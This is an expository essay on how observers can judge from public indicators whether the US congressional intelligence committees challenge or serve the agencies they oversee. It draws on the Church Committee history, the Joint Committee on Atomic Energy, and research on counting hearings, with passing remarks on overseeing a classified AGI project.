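# Empirical indicators of adversarial and captured intelligence oversight

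## How Congress oversees secret agencies, and what an indicator must show

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, established in 1976, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, established in 1977, oversee the United States' intelligence agencies. Oversight means reviewing what an agency does and how it runs its programs, both during the programs and afterwards. Most congressional committees do much of this work in public, but the intelligence committees do nearly all of it in closed sessions. Outsiders therefore have to rely on visible signs to judge whether the committees challenge the agencies or have come to serve them. These signs include the hearings they hold, the laws they pass, the budgets they change, the critical reports they publish, and how often their members change. Political scientists have counted many of these signs, mostly for the American committees.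 The same difficulty would arise with a classified government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work), because its overseers would also meet in private.

### The scandal that produced the committees

Congress created the CIA in 1947 and left its supervision to small subcommittees of the armed services and appropriations committees. Snider's *The Agency and the Hill* (2008), a history published by the CIA's own Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes the subcommittees' leaders as powerful, protective of the agency and very busy. They oversaw the whole defense budget, and the CIA was a small part of it. Some also preferred not to know what the agency was doing. Johnson's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003) reports that when CIA director James Schlesinger tried to give Senator John Stennis a full account of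 operations abroad in 1973, Stennis replied, "No, no, my boy, don't tell me."

That same year Schlesinger was angry to discover that his staff had not told him about the agency's link to a burglary by White House operatives, and he ordered them to report anything in the CIA's past that might cause trouble. The resulting compilation ran to 693 pages and became known as the "family jewels". It covered mail opening, surveillance of Americans, drug experiments on people without their knowledge, and dealings with organized crime over plans to kill Fidel Castro. William Colby, the next director, privately told four of the agency's overseers about it. Only one of them, Representative Lucien Nedzi, asked to see it, and he took no action after reading it.

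On December 22, 1974, the *New York Times* reported much of this on its front page, including the CIA's files on as many as 10,000 Americans in the antiwar movement. Eight days later President Ford signed the Hughes-Ryan amendment, which Congress had passed after an earlier dispute over CIA activities in Chile. It required the president to personally approve every covert action (a secret operation to influence events abroad) and to have six committees informed of it. In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 for an investigation under Senator Frank Church, and kept every leader of the old CIA subcommittees off it.

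The Church Committee worked for 15 months, held 126 hearings, conducted more than 800 interviews and published 14 volumes. It concluded that the CIA had sometimes broken the law and violated Americans' rights, but it rejected Church's own description of the agency as a "rogue elephant". It also concluded that the overseers had known very little, and that this had allowed many of the abuses. As a remedy, it proposed a permanent Senate intelligence committee.

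The House investigation went less smoothly. The House first gave it to Nedzi, whom some colleagues already saw as a "co-opted congressman". Then the *Times* reported that he had read the family jewels and done nothing about them. Otis Pike took over and fought the agency and the White House for documents, but the full House voted 246 to 124 to suppress his report. The Senate created its permanent committee in May 1976 by 72 votes to 22, and the House created its own in July 1977 by 227 to 171.

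Snider adds that the old subcommittees had kept no records of their activities, which matters for measuring oversight. When colleagues challenged them in 1975, the subcommittees could not show what, if anything, they had done.

### Powers, money and closed doors

The new committees got much stronger tools. The *Rules of Procedure of the Select Committee on Intelligence*, and the founding resolution attached to them, let the Senate committee subpoena witnesses and documents, take sworn testimony, open investigations and run audits with its own staff. Since 1980 the law has required the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed". That duty covers significant planned activities, illegal activities and serious failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018). But the committees have exclusive legislative authority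 over little more than the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence, and share jurisdiction over the Pentagon's intelligence agencies with other committees, according to an earlier report from the same service, also titled *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (Halchin and Kaiser, 2012). The Senate also limited committee members to eight years to keep the agencies from co-opting them, but has since dropped the limit.

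The intelligence committees are weakest in controlling money. Congress funds a program in two steps. The intelligence committees first write an authorization law, which approves the program and sets a ceiling on its spending. The appropriations committees then write an appropriation law, which provides the money. The CIA's share is part of the defense budget. Appropriators can provide less than the ceiling but, in theory, no more. Snider explains, however, that the CIA frequently paid for overseas operations with supplemental appropriations that had not been authorized.

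An intelligence committee frustrated with an agency can't count on changing the agency's funding by itself. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, call funding Congress's strongest lever and argue that splitting power between authorizing and appropriations committees weakens it. The appropriators, who control the money, usually have not seen the classified material on which the authorizers base their judgments, and intelligence officials much prefer dealing with the appropriators. The 9/11 Commission urged Congress to combine the two powers in one committee, but Congress did not do so.

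Meetings of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence are formally open unless the Senate's standing rules allow the committee to close them, but most of its hearings are closed. The Lugar Center, which grades congressional committees on their oversight, counted 91 hearings in 2019 and 2020, 85 of them closed. It gives this committee no grade because so much of the work is not public. The public may learn very little about a closed session. In the committee's online list, the entry for one session in December 2021 gives only a date, a time and the title "Closed Briefing: Intelligence Matters".

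The committees closed their doors because their subject is secret, but also for a political reason. The first chairmen, Daniel Inouye in the Senate and Edward Boland in the House, faced agencies that doubted whether politicians could keep a secret. By Snider's account, they kept a low profile partly to earn the agencies' confidence and partly to make members less tempted to leak for party advantage. This improved their access. But a committee that depends on an agency's confidence has a lasting reason not to quarrel with it in public, even if it does so in private.

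The Senate and House committees can vote to disclose classified information. If the president objects in writing, the full Senate can decide whether to release what its committee voted to disclose. The House committee needs a majority of the House to overcome such an objection. In 2012, Halchin and Kaiser found no sign that the Senate committee had ever disclosed classified information on its own.

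### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways Congress learns of trouble in an agency. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, to detect and deter violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, complain about violations, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. Legislators then respond to the complaints.

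McCubbins and Schwartz meant this partly as a defense of Congress. A legislature that runs few patrols may still control its agencies, because the people hurt by a bad decision will notice it sooner and with less effort than a committee sampling files, and the prospect of their complaints may keep the agency in line. Legislators also have their own reasons to prefer alarms. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's point that routine checking takes time and effort and brings little electoral reward, whereas answering an alarm makes headlines. This preference can change, however. Joel Aberbach, whose research Johnson summarizes, found patrols more common than alarms in the later Congresses he studied, although his research covered domestic policy.

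Fire-alarm oversight depends on outsiders noticing problems, and few outsiders can see what intelligence agencies do. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, told Grossman and Simon that intelligence is a "black box", without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of the government. He contrasted it with Walter Reed, the military hospital, where *Washington Post* reporters had brought problems to Congress's attention. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, the political scientist Amy Zegart reports that of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, 1,101 dealt with foreign policy of any kind, and intelligence draws less support than foreign policy generally. That leaves people inside the agencies to raise the alarm, but they work in a culture that prizes confidentiality and risk investigation if they go to the press.

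Alarms do sometimes ring. The *Times* raised one in 1974 and another in December 2005, when it revealed that the National Security Agency was monitoring international calls and emails without warrants. But the 1974 story owed a lot to chance. Snider points out that the paper could not have run it without the family jewels, which existed only because a new director had lost his temper.

If alarms are this rare, oversight has to rely mostly on patrols, and secrecy hinders those too. Grossman and Simon cite former Senator Mike DeWine on agency witnesses: "They answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions." A member who doesn't already know something about a program may never think to ask about it.

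### What good oversight consists of

Indicators of good oversight require a definition of good oversight, and people disagree about what it is. But Zegart interviewed more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and found wide agreement on four tasks. Overseers should make sure that intelligence activities stay within the law. They should give strategic guidance and set funding so that resources match priorities. They should examine and improve current programs, and they should inform the public about the vital role that secret agencies play in national security.

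Among her interviewees, legislators and their staff stressed legal compliance, while intelligence officials stressed the task of building public support. That last task complicates measurement. An agency that can't talk about its own work has some right to expect its overseers to speak up for it, and the House committee observed in 1996 that intelligence has "no natural advocates in the public at large". So when a member praises the CIA on television, the praise alone doesn't show whether the member is doing part of the job or has been won over by the agency.

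The Congressional Research Service describes a similar range of views about the purpose of oversight. Some think the committees exist mainly to help the agencies perform better. Others see them as a counterweight to the president, or as a check on the agencies themselves. Members who hold the first view might write few critical reports and still be doing what they think oversight requires.

### Indicators and validity

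An indicator is something observable that serves as evidence of a quality nobody can observe directly. Its validity is the degree to which it measures that quality. For example, trips to the dentist could be an indicator of how well a family looks after its teeth. Two people who count the trips will get the same number. But a family may go often because it is careful or because its teeth are rotting, and a family that never goes may have excellent teeth or may be neglecting them. Even an accurate count is therefore weak evidence of care. Details of what happened at each visit would be better evidence.

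Researchers who study Congress have faced the same problem. MacDonald (2023) examined the substance of one committee's oversight and found that, over roughly three decades, it shifted from scrutinizing agencies' decisions toward discussing problems in the committee's field. Research that relied on hearing counts alone had found a different pattern. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) takes up an old warning that oversight "is not a single variable" and reports that Congress oversees the executive branch more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Both findings concern oversight in fields far more open than intelligence.

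An indicator helps classify an intelligence committee only if it is more common among one kind of committee than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of committees that challenge their agencies hold weekly briefings, and so do 90 percent of captured committees (those that have come to serve the agency's interests instead of the public's). Weekly briefings then don't help distinguish the two. Suppose instead that 60 percent of challenging committees publish a critical report in a given two-year Congress, compared with 20 percent of captured ones. A challenging committee is then three times as likely to publish one. An observer who started at even odds should, after seeing such a report, be 75 percent confident that the committee is a challenging one, which leaves a one in four chance of being wrong. Real cases are harder to classify, since a committee may also be weak because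 its members lack time or knowledge, or may be tough only when the other party holds the presidency.

Zegart, who went on to count hearings and bills, gives two reasons why good oversight is hard to observe, even for a researcher who counts carefully. One is that much of it leaves no record. Committee staff telephone and email agency officials all the time, and no data set contains those exchanges. When Aberbach ranked the methods of oversight by how often committees used them, staff communication with agency personnel came first and oversight hearings came third. A researcher who works from the public record therefore misses the most common form of oversight and, when a committee meets in secret, most of the rest.

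Her other reason is that officials anticipate oversight. An official considering a doubtful operation may drop it at the thought of explaining it to a committee, a prospect some intelligence officials call "the threat of the green felt table". Grossman and Simon also regard the power to shame officials in private as a strong deterrent. Zegart thinks this anticipatory oversight can be potent, but notes that it looks like no oversight from the outside. The operation never happens, so there is no scandal or hearing to count. A committee that never asks its agency anything may leave the same blank record. Telling the two apart takes evidence from inside the agency, such as a withdrawn plan or a memo in which an official worries about what the committee would say, and such papers tend to come out years later, if ever.

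## Adversarial, captured, neglectful and partisan overseers

A committee that never asks its agency questions may have sided with the agency, or its members may not be paying attention. Four definitions help distinguish such cases.

Adversarial oversight tests an agency's claims and penalizes the agency when the evidence warrants it, whichever party holds the presidency. The penalty might be a smaller budget, a canceled program, a new legal limit or a public rebuke. Captured oversight, which some writers call co-optation, serves the agency's interests instead of the public's. Neglect is weak oversight by members who have no loyalty to the agency but lack the time, knowledge or electoral reward to do better. Under partisan hostility, members are harsh on the agency when the other party holds the White House and gentle when their own does.

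A committee can be adversarial without being hostile. Its members have done their job even when they vote to fund a program in full, as long as they examined it closely, found it sound and would have voted differently on worse evidence.

How much work a committee does doesn't show whose side it takes. A committee can meet every week and read everything, all to get its agency more money. Another can meet only twice a year and question the agency harshly both times. Measures of activity, however exact, can therefore at best reveal neglect, not capture.

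Friendliness alone doesn't establish capture either. Johnson cites Aberbach's finding that most oversight "takes place in a general advocacy context". Iowa's senators, for example, sit on the Agriculture Committee and are expected to speak up for farmers. A captured committee goes further and sides with its agency even when the agency's interest conflicts with the public's.

### Johnson's four types and Smist's two kinds

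Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked on the Church Committee's staff, has sorted the members themselves. Johnson (2008), in *The Church Committee Investigation of 1975 and the Evolution of Modern Intelligence*, describes four ways in which legislators have responded since 1975 to the call for more accountability:

- Ostriches bury their heads in the sand and leave intelligence to the executive branch, as most of Congress did before 1975.
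- Cheerleaders see their job mainly as explaining the value of intelligence to the public and supplying the agencies with money and encouragement.
- Lemon-suckers consistently find fault with American spying and with attempts to overthrow unfriendly governments.
- Guardians act as the agencies' partners in Congress, but they also examine budgets and operations persistently and demand competent, lawful behavior.

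Johnson thinks the guardian fits democratic theory best. He also reports that a majority of members have been cheerleaders.

*Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* (Slick, 2018), a former CIA officer's review of Johnson's later book on the subject, gives the book's example of each type: Senator Barry Goldwater in his early years as the ostrich, Representative Newt Gingrich as the cheerleader, Senator Daniel Moynihan as the lemon-sucker and Representative Lee Hamilton as the guardian. Real members shift between these ideal types.

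The four types don't correspond exactly to the four conditions. Inactivity defines the ostrich, while attitude defines the other three, so a cheerleader may be lazy or hardworking. A cheerleader isn't necessarily captured, since praising the agencies can be part of the job. The guardian comes closest to being adversarial in the sense used here. A lemon-sucker doesn't qualify, because someone who always finds fault isn't responding to evidence.

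Johnson's types also don't account for party. A partisan member will look like a lemon-sucker under one president and a cheerleader under the next. The intelligence committees were mostly bipartisan until the 1980s, when covert action in Nicaragua split them, and Johnson dates a longer partisan era from the early 1990s. In 1997 the Senate committee's hearings on Anthony Lake, President Clinton's nominee to run the CIA, became so bitter that Lake withdrew. Two decades later, Slick thought the House committee chairman's partisan conduct, apparently directed by the White House, had left the committee unable to play a serious part in investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election.

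Frank Smist, another political scientist, classified oversight rather than overseers. His *Congress Oversees the United States Intelligence Community* (1994) draws on interviews with legislators and officials to distinguish "institutional" oversight, which is conservative and supportive, from "investigative" oversight, which is radical and questioning. His investigative cases include the Pike committee. Although the House suppressed its report, the committee got Secretary of State Henry Kissinger to admit that presidents controlled covert actions. Until then, presidents had relied on "plausible deniability", arranging operations so that they could deny knowing about them.

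Johnson uses Smist's labels a little differently, to distinguish routine hearings from hearings driven by scandal. The two usages often agree, but not always. In 2002 the House and Senate intelligence committees jointly investigated the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks. Because a disaster prompted the inquiry, it was investigative oversight by Johnson's usage. But Johnson found most members reluctant to push for major reform, and after accusations of leaks they let the FBI, one of the agencies under investigation, investigate and polygraph the committee. The inquiry was far less confrontational than its occasion would suggest.

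### Does a weak record show capture?

People who call the intelligence committees captured usually begin from how little the committees produce. Spelled out, their argument goes like this:

1. The committees do little that anyone can see. They hold fewer hearings and handle fewer bills than other committees.
2. They could do more, because the law gives them subpoenas, staff and a right to information.
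3. Their members and staff live close to the agencies and depend on them.
4. People who could challenge an agency, don't, and live close to it have probably come to share its interests.
5. So the committees are probably captured.

There is good evidence for the third premise. Hamilton, a former chair of the House committee, recalled that the CIA invites overseers to headquarters, gives them a nice dinner and courts them. When Johnson wrote in 2003, most staff members on both committees had come from the secret agencies, and a remarkable number went back. The best known was George Tenet, a Senate committee staff member who later ran the CIA.

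The second premise is weaker. Of 87 reports that the agencies owed the House committee on May 1, 2002, 92 percent were late. A committee that can't get its reports may look idle for reasons outside its control. Even a dedicated overseer can miss wrongdoing. Hamilton, whom Johnson regards as one, chaired the House committee when White House staff were secretly selling arms to Iran and using the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua, and he believed the conspirators' first denials.

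The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, but Zegart explains the same facts differently. Legislators want to be reelected, and intelligence work doesn't help them do it. Voters care more about domestic issues than foreign ones, and in the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections they ranked foreign policy last. Few interest groups follow the subject, and those that do have little money. Only seven of the hundred largest campaign contributors over twenty years had to do with foreign policy. Secrecy makes this worse because a company that builds spy satellites can't lobby for them in public the way a fighter plane manufacturer can, and the legislator whose district contains the factory can't say much about it either.

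Geography also weakens members' incentive to oversee intelligence. Farmers cluster in Iowa, so Iowa reliably elects members of Congress who know about farm subsidies, but the people who care about intelligence are scattered across the country. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Zegart that no member "ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on an intelligence committee. A member who skips the reading may therefore have no feelings about the CIA, good or bad.

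Zegart also doubts that fear of co-optation explains the intelligence committees' term limits. She points out that Congress never limited service on the armed services committees, which presumably face the same danger. She thinks the limits lasted because they let members move on quickly to committees that do more for their constituents. As further evidence that members don't value the assignment, she notes that the share who also held top leadership posts fell from 73 percent in 1987 to 33 percent in 2007 on the Senate committee, and from 47 percent to 25 percent on the House committee.

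Neither point is decisive. The armed services committees work much more in the open, so Congress had some reason to worry more about the intelligence committees. The Senate also abolished the limits in 2005, which is odd if they suited senators. And the Senate committee's share of leaders was only 35 percent in 1977, so by 2007 it had roughly returned to where it began. Still, Zegart's broader explanation is enough to defeat the fourth premise, because neglect is very common among busy politicians and would produce the same thin record as capture.

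One would expect captured members, but not neglectful ones, to put effort into helping the agency, by defending its budget or talking colleagues out of an inquiry. Johnson's finding that most members are cheerleaders is hard to explain by neglect alone, although even a neglectful member might praise the CIA, since that takes much less time than reading its budget. Neglect may also turn into capture, because a member who knows little about a program has to rely on the agency's account of it and may end up repeating that account.

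Johnson thinks co-optation is less of a problem than the widespread belief, especially among Republicans, that Congress should defer to the executive branch on national security. Deferential and captured members behave alike as long as the president and the agency agree. In a dispute between the two, a deferential member would probably back the president and a captured member the agency.

### Four members who changed

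Members who changed their approach offer a test of these definitions because their powers stayed much the same. Chairmen matter most here because, according to Johnson, the other members are usually content to be advocates if the chairman is.

Edward Boland, a Democrat and the House committee's first chairman, often tried to stifle aggressive oversight until two junior members, Les Aspin and Roman Mazzoli, pushed him to act. He became a strong overseer after clashing with William Casey, President Reagan's CIA director, over secret operations in Nicaragua. In Slick's summary of the book, Boland went from cheerleader to guardian and then to lemon-sucker, sponsoring a ban on spending for covert programs in Central America.

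Boland was gentle under a Democratic president and tough under a Republican one. He may have been responding to evidence, but partisan hostility would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from his record alone which explanation is right.

Barry Goldwater, a Republican who chaired the Senate committee under Reagan, disliked oversight so much that he used one hearing to complain about leaks from Congress. He became somewhat more critical after Casey misled him about CIA operations in Nicaragua. Johnson calls this conversion modest, but it is better evidence than Boland's larger one that Casey's conduct mattered, because party loyalty gave Goldwater a reason not to become more critical.

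Richard Shelby, an Alabama Republican who also chaired the Senate committee, changed for a pettier reason. A senior staff member told Johnson that Shelby "didn't do much" in his early days on the committee. He became an aggressive overseer after Tenet failed to invite him to the ceremony naming CIA headquarters after George H. W. Bush. In 2002 he complained on the Senate floor that the executive branch kept promising witnesses and withdrawing them. His own party held the White House, so his toughness wasn't partisan. It may not have started from evidence about the CIA's performance either, although his complaint about witnesses was legitimate. Someone judging him only by his questions would have considered him a model overseer.

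Porter Goss is the hardest of the four to classify. A Florida Republican and former CIA officer, he chaired the House committee from 1997 and spent more time in its offices than any chairman before him. Johnson says the committee's reports under Goss were often hard-hitting, but also cites a description of him as an "unrelenting cheerleader" for the agencies. According to Johnson, Goss shifted from critic to advocate when George W. Bush replaced Clinton. The shift looks partisan, but capture could also explain it, alone or combined with partisanship, because Goss had attacked Clinton on the agencies' behalf, complaining that the administration neglected intelligence. His level of activity doesn't help distinguish these explanations, since he was active throughout.

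Criticism of an agency is therefore stronger evidence when the president belongs to the member's own party than when the president is an opponent. The critic's aim also matters. Someone who says an agency has too little money is criticizing the government, but that criticism doesn't hurt the agency.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Goss was only one member, but from 1946 to 1977 an entire congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, devoted itself to expanding the program it oversaw. The committee was expert, powerful and busy. It is also an obvious precedent for the overseers of a classified AGI project, since the program it supervised was secret, urgent and highly technical.

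After the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress put atomic energy under a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Some legislators were uneasy about giving it so much power, and the same law created a joint committee to oversee it. The 9/11 Commission later named the joint committee as a possible model for intelligence oversight, which prompted the Congressional Research Service to publish a history of the committee, *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, in 2004.

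The Joint Committee had nine senators and nine representatives. It received every bill on atomic energy, and it is the only permanent joint committee in modern times to have had the authority to write legislation. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase that Congress later copied for the intelligence committees. The committee averaged about 20 staff members at a time when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks, and it could also use the commission's personnel. Its senators held the hearings on nominees to the commission, and up to three of them sat with the Senate Appropriations Committee when it considered the atomic budget.

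The committee's powers grew over time. From 1951, the commission had to submit certain proposed actions to the committee and wait 30 days, which gave members a chance to block them. In 1954, Congress required that the committee also be kept informed of the Defense Department's atomic work, and allowed it to classify information itself. The committee wrote an annual authorization bill for parts of the commission's work from 1955, and for all of it from 1963. If the House and Senate passed different versions, committee members reconciled them.

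Other legislators knew much less. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

#### What the committee pushed for

Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal describe the committee's first three years as fairly passive in their 1961 study, which the Congressional Research Service draws on heavily. In late 1949 the committee began pressing a "willing but cautious" commission to expand its programs. Observers have credited the committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, from hostile Navy commanders, and with almost all the progress in civilian nuclear power. It rejected budget ceilings that ruled out projects it wanted. During one fight over the commission's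 funding, it kept the Senate in session until dawn to get a compromise the commission could accept.

The committee did quarrel with the commission. Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953, withheld some information on the grounds that he was also a confidential adviser to President Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson led a long fight against him, and Strauss declined a second term in 1958. The committee agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after McCone assured it that he shared its view of how to run the commission. McCone then worked with the committee to develop programs, even when they conflicted with the president's budget policy.

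The fight over information was normal for overseers. But Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a chapter from a very critical history by Kennedy Maize, argues that members angry with the commission generally thought it was moving too slowly. They were pushing it further in the direction it was already going. A researcher counting confrontations would still score all this as vigorous oversight.

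#### The charge and the reply

Green and Rosenthal saw the committee's "positive sense of mission" as its essence. The committee influenced policy mainly by taking part in the executive branch's decisions before they were final. As a result, the committee and the executive settled many important questions through negotiation, without public debate, and Congress received one finished proposal instead of several options.

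Members who helped design a program have to judge their own work when they review it. They also can't easily tell the public that a reactor or weapon was a mistake if they spent years demanding it. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, raised part of the problem in 1960, when he said there was only "a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. When Symington joined the committee, he was shocked by the influence that Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had within it.

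People also moved between the two bodies. James Ramey was a lawyer for the commission before he became the committee's executive director in 1956. President Kennedy nominated him to the commission in 1962, and he became one of its most influential members. Chet Holifield, who dominated the House side of the committee for decades, later lobbied for General Electric on nuclear matters, according to Power Magazine.

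It is less clear that the commission had captured the committee, because the committee often gave the orders. An encyclopedia of Congress quoted by the Congressional Research Service says the commission sank to the role of an "operating board" under Congress's guidance. "Capture" still fits if an agency's interests include the growth of its program. On that reading, the committee's members served the program and overrode the commission's leaders when those leaders were too cautious.

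Defenders of the Joint Committee can point to its results. Green and Rosenthal judged that with ordinary committees the country would almost certainly have invested much less in atomic energy and had considerably less advanced technology. The Spectator (1967) reported on a study by Mr. Burn, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, which found American arrangements well suited to developing nuclear power efficiently and cited the committee's vigor. The committee also got information that no other committee could get, early enough to change decisions, and it was rarely partisan. Many members of Congress wanted it to promote atomic energy during the Cold War, so it was not secretly betraying them by doing so.

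These are real achievements, but they mostly show that the committee was good at building things. They are not evidence that anyone with its access was asking whether the country was building too much, or too dangerously. Green and Rosenthal's finding about higher spending supports the defenders only if the extra money was well spent, and the committee was badly placed to judge that. The defenders have a stronger case on access, because a committee that hears about decisions afterward can't prevent mistakes, however independent it is.

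#### Why Congress abolished it

As commercial reactors came into operation, safety groups objected that the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. By the early 1970s some of the committee's own members shared these doubts, and its unity weakened. In 1973 Dixie Lee Ray, the commission's new chairman, reorganized its staff without the committee's approval, and the members were too divided to stop her.

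In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into a regulator and a research agency, and the House gave another committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear power alongside the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. That December the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802 Nuclear Energy Reports* (1974) presented President Ford with Senator Symington's bill requiring the Joint Committee's members to report to both houses every year, in open session as far as possible. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished it in August 1977, a month after the House created its intelligence committee.

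The pressure that ended the committee came largely from people without its privileged access, such as safety groups and other legislators. Civilian reactors were in public view and had people living nearby, which is true of few intelligence programs.

### Four committees with the same number of hearings

Four hypothetical committees, one adversarial, one captured, one neglectful and one partisan, each hold 40 hearings on the same secret agency in a two-year Congress, so they can't be told apart by the number of hearings. The agency is building a surveillance satellite that is late and over budget. The table gives each committee's most likely response to three subsequent events.

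| Committee | An engineer brings evidence that the satellite doesn't work | Another committee proposes cutting the agency's budget | The other party wins the presidency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Demands the test data, and cuts the program if the engineer is right | Judges the cut on its merits | Carries on as before |
| Captured | Accepts the agency's answer, or asks for more money to fix the satellite | Fights the cut | Carries on as before |
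| Neglectful | Thanks the engineer and moves on | Barely reacts | Carries on as before |
| Partisan | Publicizes the problem if it embarrasses an opposing president, and otherwise plays it down | Asks which president the cut would hurt | Reverses its behavior |

No single event distinguishes all four types of committee. The captured and neglectful committees may both ignore the engineer, but only the captured one will work to save the agency's budget. The partisan committee may look adversarial until the presidency changes hands. Even then, a change in its behavior is not conclusive, because its chairman and majority may change at about the same time.

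The engineer's evidence is the most useful of the three and the hardest to get. If the satellite works, an adversarial committee will approve the money after examining the satellite, and a captured committee will approve it too. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know from an independent source that the program is failing, and then see how the committee responds.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy stayed up all night to support its agency's budget. It also pressed for expansion under both Truman and Eisenhower, so party doesn't explain its enthusiasm. Its response to bad news was more mixed. Some members began to doubt nuclear power once critics raised safety problems, though by then the committee had existed for about 25 years.

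## Counting hearings

Political scientists usually measure oversight by counting hearings. A hearing is a concrete event that anyone can tally, as Jennifer Selin and Grace Moore point out in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, and some committees hold far more of them than others. But a researcher has to make several decisions before counting, and for a committee that meets in secret, those decisions can change the total more than tenfold.

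### How researchers make a count

Counting hearings requires a list of meetings. For the Senate, this can come from the notices that committees send to the Office of the Senate Daily Digest. A 1977 rule requires them to report the time, place and purpose of every meeting, according to congress.wiki's *Extensions of Remarks* (2026), a copy of part of the *Congressional Record*. Other researchers use committee websites or collections of published transcripts. A list built from transcripts leaves out closed sessions whose transcripts are still secret, which hardly matters for an agriculture committee but removes most of the record of an intelligence committee.

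The researcher then chooses a unit, since a three-day hearing can count once or three times. McGrath, in *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, counted each committee's hearing days in each year from 1947 to 2006. The average was about 22, but one committee reached 417 in one year, which was possible because committees often hold more than one hearing on the same day.

Most researchers remove hearings on bills because they deal with writing new laws, not with how an agency carries out existing ones. MacDonald, in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, usually identified these hearings by a bill number on the transcript's title page. If there was none, he checked the description of the hearing and the chair's opening statement. When he later read a sample of 368 hearings he had classed as non-legislative, only three were about bills.

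Finally, the researcher decides whether to include closed sessions. A count without them would include almost no intelligence committee hearings. Zegart cites Johnson's finding that the committees averaged fewer than two public hearings a year between 1975 and 1990.

### Zegart's fifteen committees

Zegart used the Daily Digest to count the hearings, including closed sessions, of seven Senate and eight House committees in 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005. The intelligence committees ranked at the bottom in every year but one. In 2005 the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, compared with 77 for Energy and Commerce, 91 for Oversight and Government Reform, and 104 for Foreign Affairs.

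She counted classified hearings too, so the gap isn't simply a result of hearings being closed to the public. The House intelligence committee would have had to more than triple its hearings to match Energy and Commerce.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. It covers only five separate years and misses 2002, when the two intelligence committees ran their joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks. The totals also appear to include hearings on bills, which would inflate the counts of committees that handle a lot of legislation. Oversight and Government Reform exists largely to investigate the rest of the government, so almost any committee would seem inactive beside it. The armed services committees would have been a closer match, since they also deal with secret programs and share responsibility for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, but Zegart didn't include them in this count.

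Her case also relies on a count of bills, in which the Senate intelligence committee again came last, and on interviews, in which nearly everyone thought that oversight was bad and getting worse.

### What counts as an oversight hearing

Many researchers count every hearing that isn't on a bill as oversight. McGrath thought this definition was too broad, so he counted only those whose brief description in the Policy Agendas Project database contained at least one of 15 words or phrases, including "oversight", "review", "investigation", "contract" and "budget request". He also ran his analysis with the broader definition and got nearly identical results. The choice of definition may therefore matter little for explaining why committees hold more hearings in some years than in others, but it matters much more for measuring how much oversight a committee does.

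To address that second question, MacDonald read the chair's opening statements from 365 non-legislative hearings held by the House Energy and Commerce Committee between 1969 and 2018, and classified each hearing by its main purpose. In 46 percent, the main purpose was to scrutinize an agency's decisions. In another 7 percent, the committee mainly studied a problem but also looked at what an agency had done about it. In 2 percent, the chair was promoting a program, such as childhood immunization. The remaining 45 percent involved no oversight. One of these, in the 1987–88 Congress, was about why car insurance, which no federal agency regulated, had become so expensive.

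A plain count of this committee's non-legislative hearings would therefore be about twice the number that mainly scrutinized an agency. MacDonald found that this proportion changed over time, so the count would also be misleading for comparing different periods. He couldn't read the opening statements of all roughly 2,700 hearings, so he used the number of executive branch witnesses as a proxy and checked it against the statements he had read. In the 1987–88 Congress, an increase from three such witnesses to six raised the estimated probability that a hearing was mainly oversight from 43 to 62 percent.

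By this measure, the committee's oversight kept shrinking after the mid-1990s, even while its hearing days recovered. The share of its hearings without an executive branch witness was under 20 percent until 1982 and almost 60 percent by 2017–18. MacDonald's result is a strong reason for caution about relying on hearing counts, though he studied only one committee and others may have behaved differently.

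Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, used a still narrower definition. For the Brookings Institution, they tracked House committees from 2019 to 2022 and Senate committees in 2021 and 2022. They counted a hearing as oversight if its subject included words such as "waste" or "mismanagement", or if an agency's inspector general testified. They looked more closely at hearings with weaker clues, such as the word "update". In every case, the hearing also had to target the federal government. Two people coded each doubtful case independently, and a third settled disagreements. By this definition, oversight of the executive branch made up 22 percent of House hearings in 2019 and 2020 and 19 percent in 2021 and 2022. In the Senate, it made up 13 percent in 2021 and 2022.

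Reynolds and Maehr also counted letters that committee chairs had signed and their committees had made public. Counting only hearings would have overstated the decline in oversight in 2020, when the pandemic made it unsafe for members to meet. House committees held 45 percent fewer oversight hearings than in 2019 but sent 44 percent more oversight letters.

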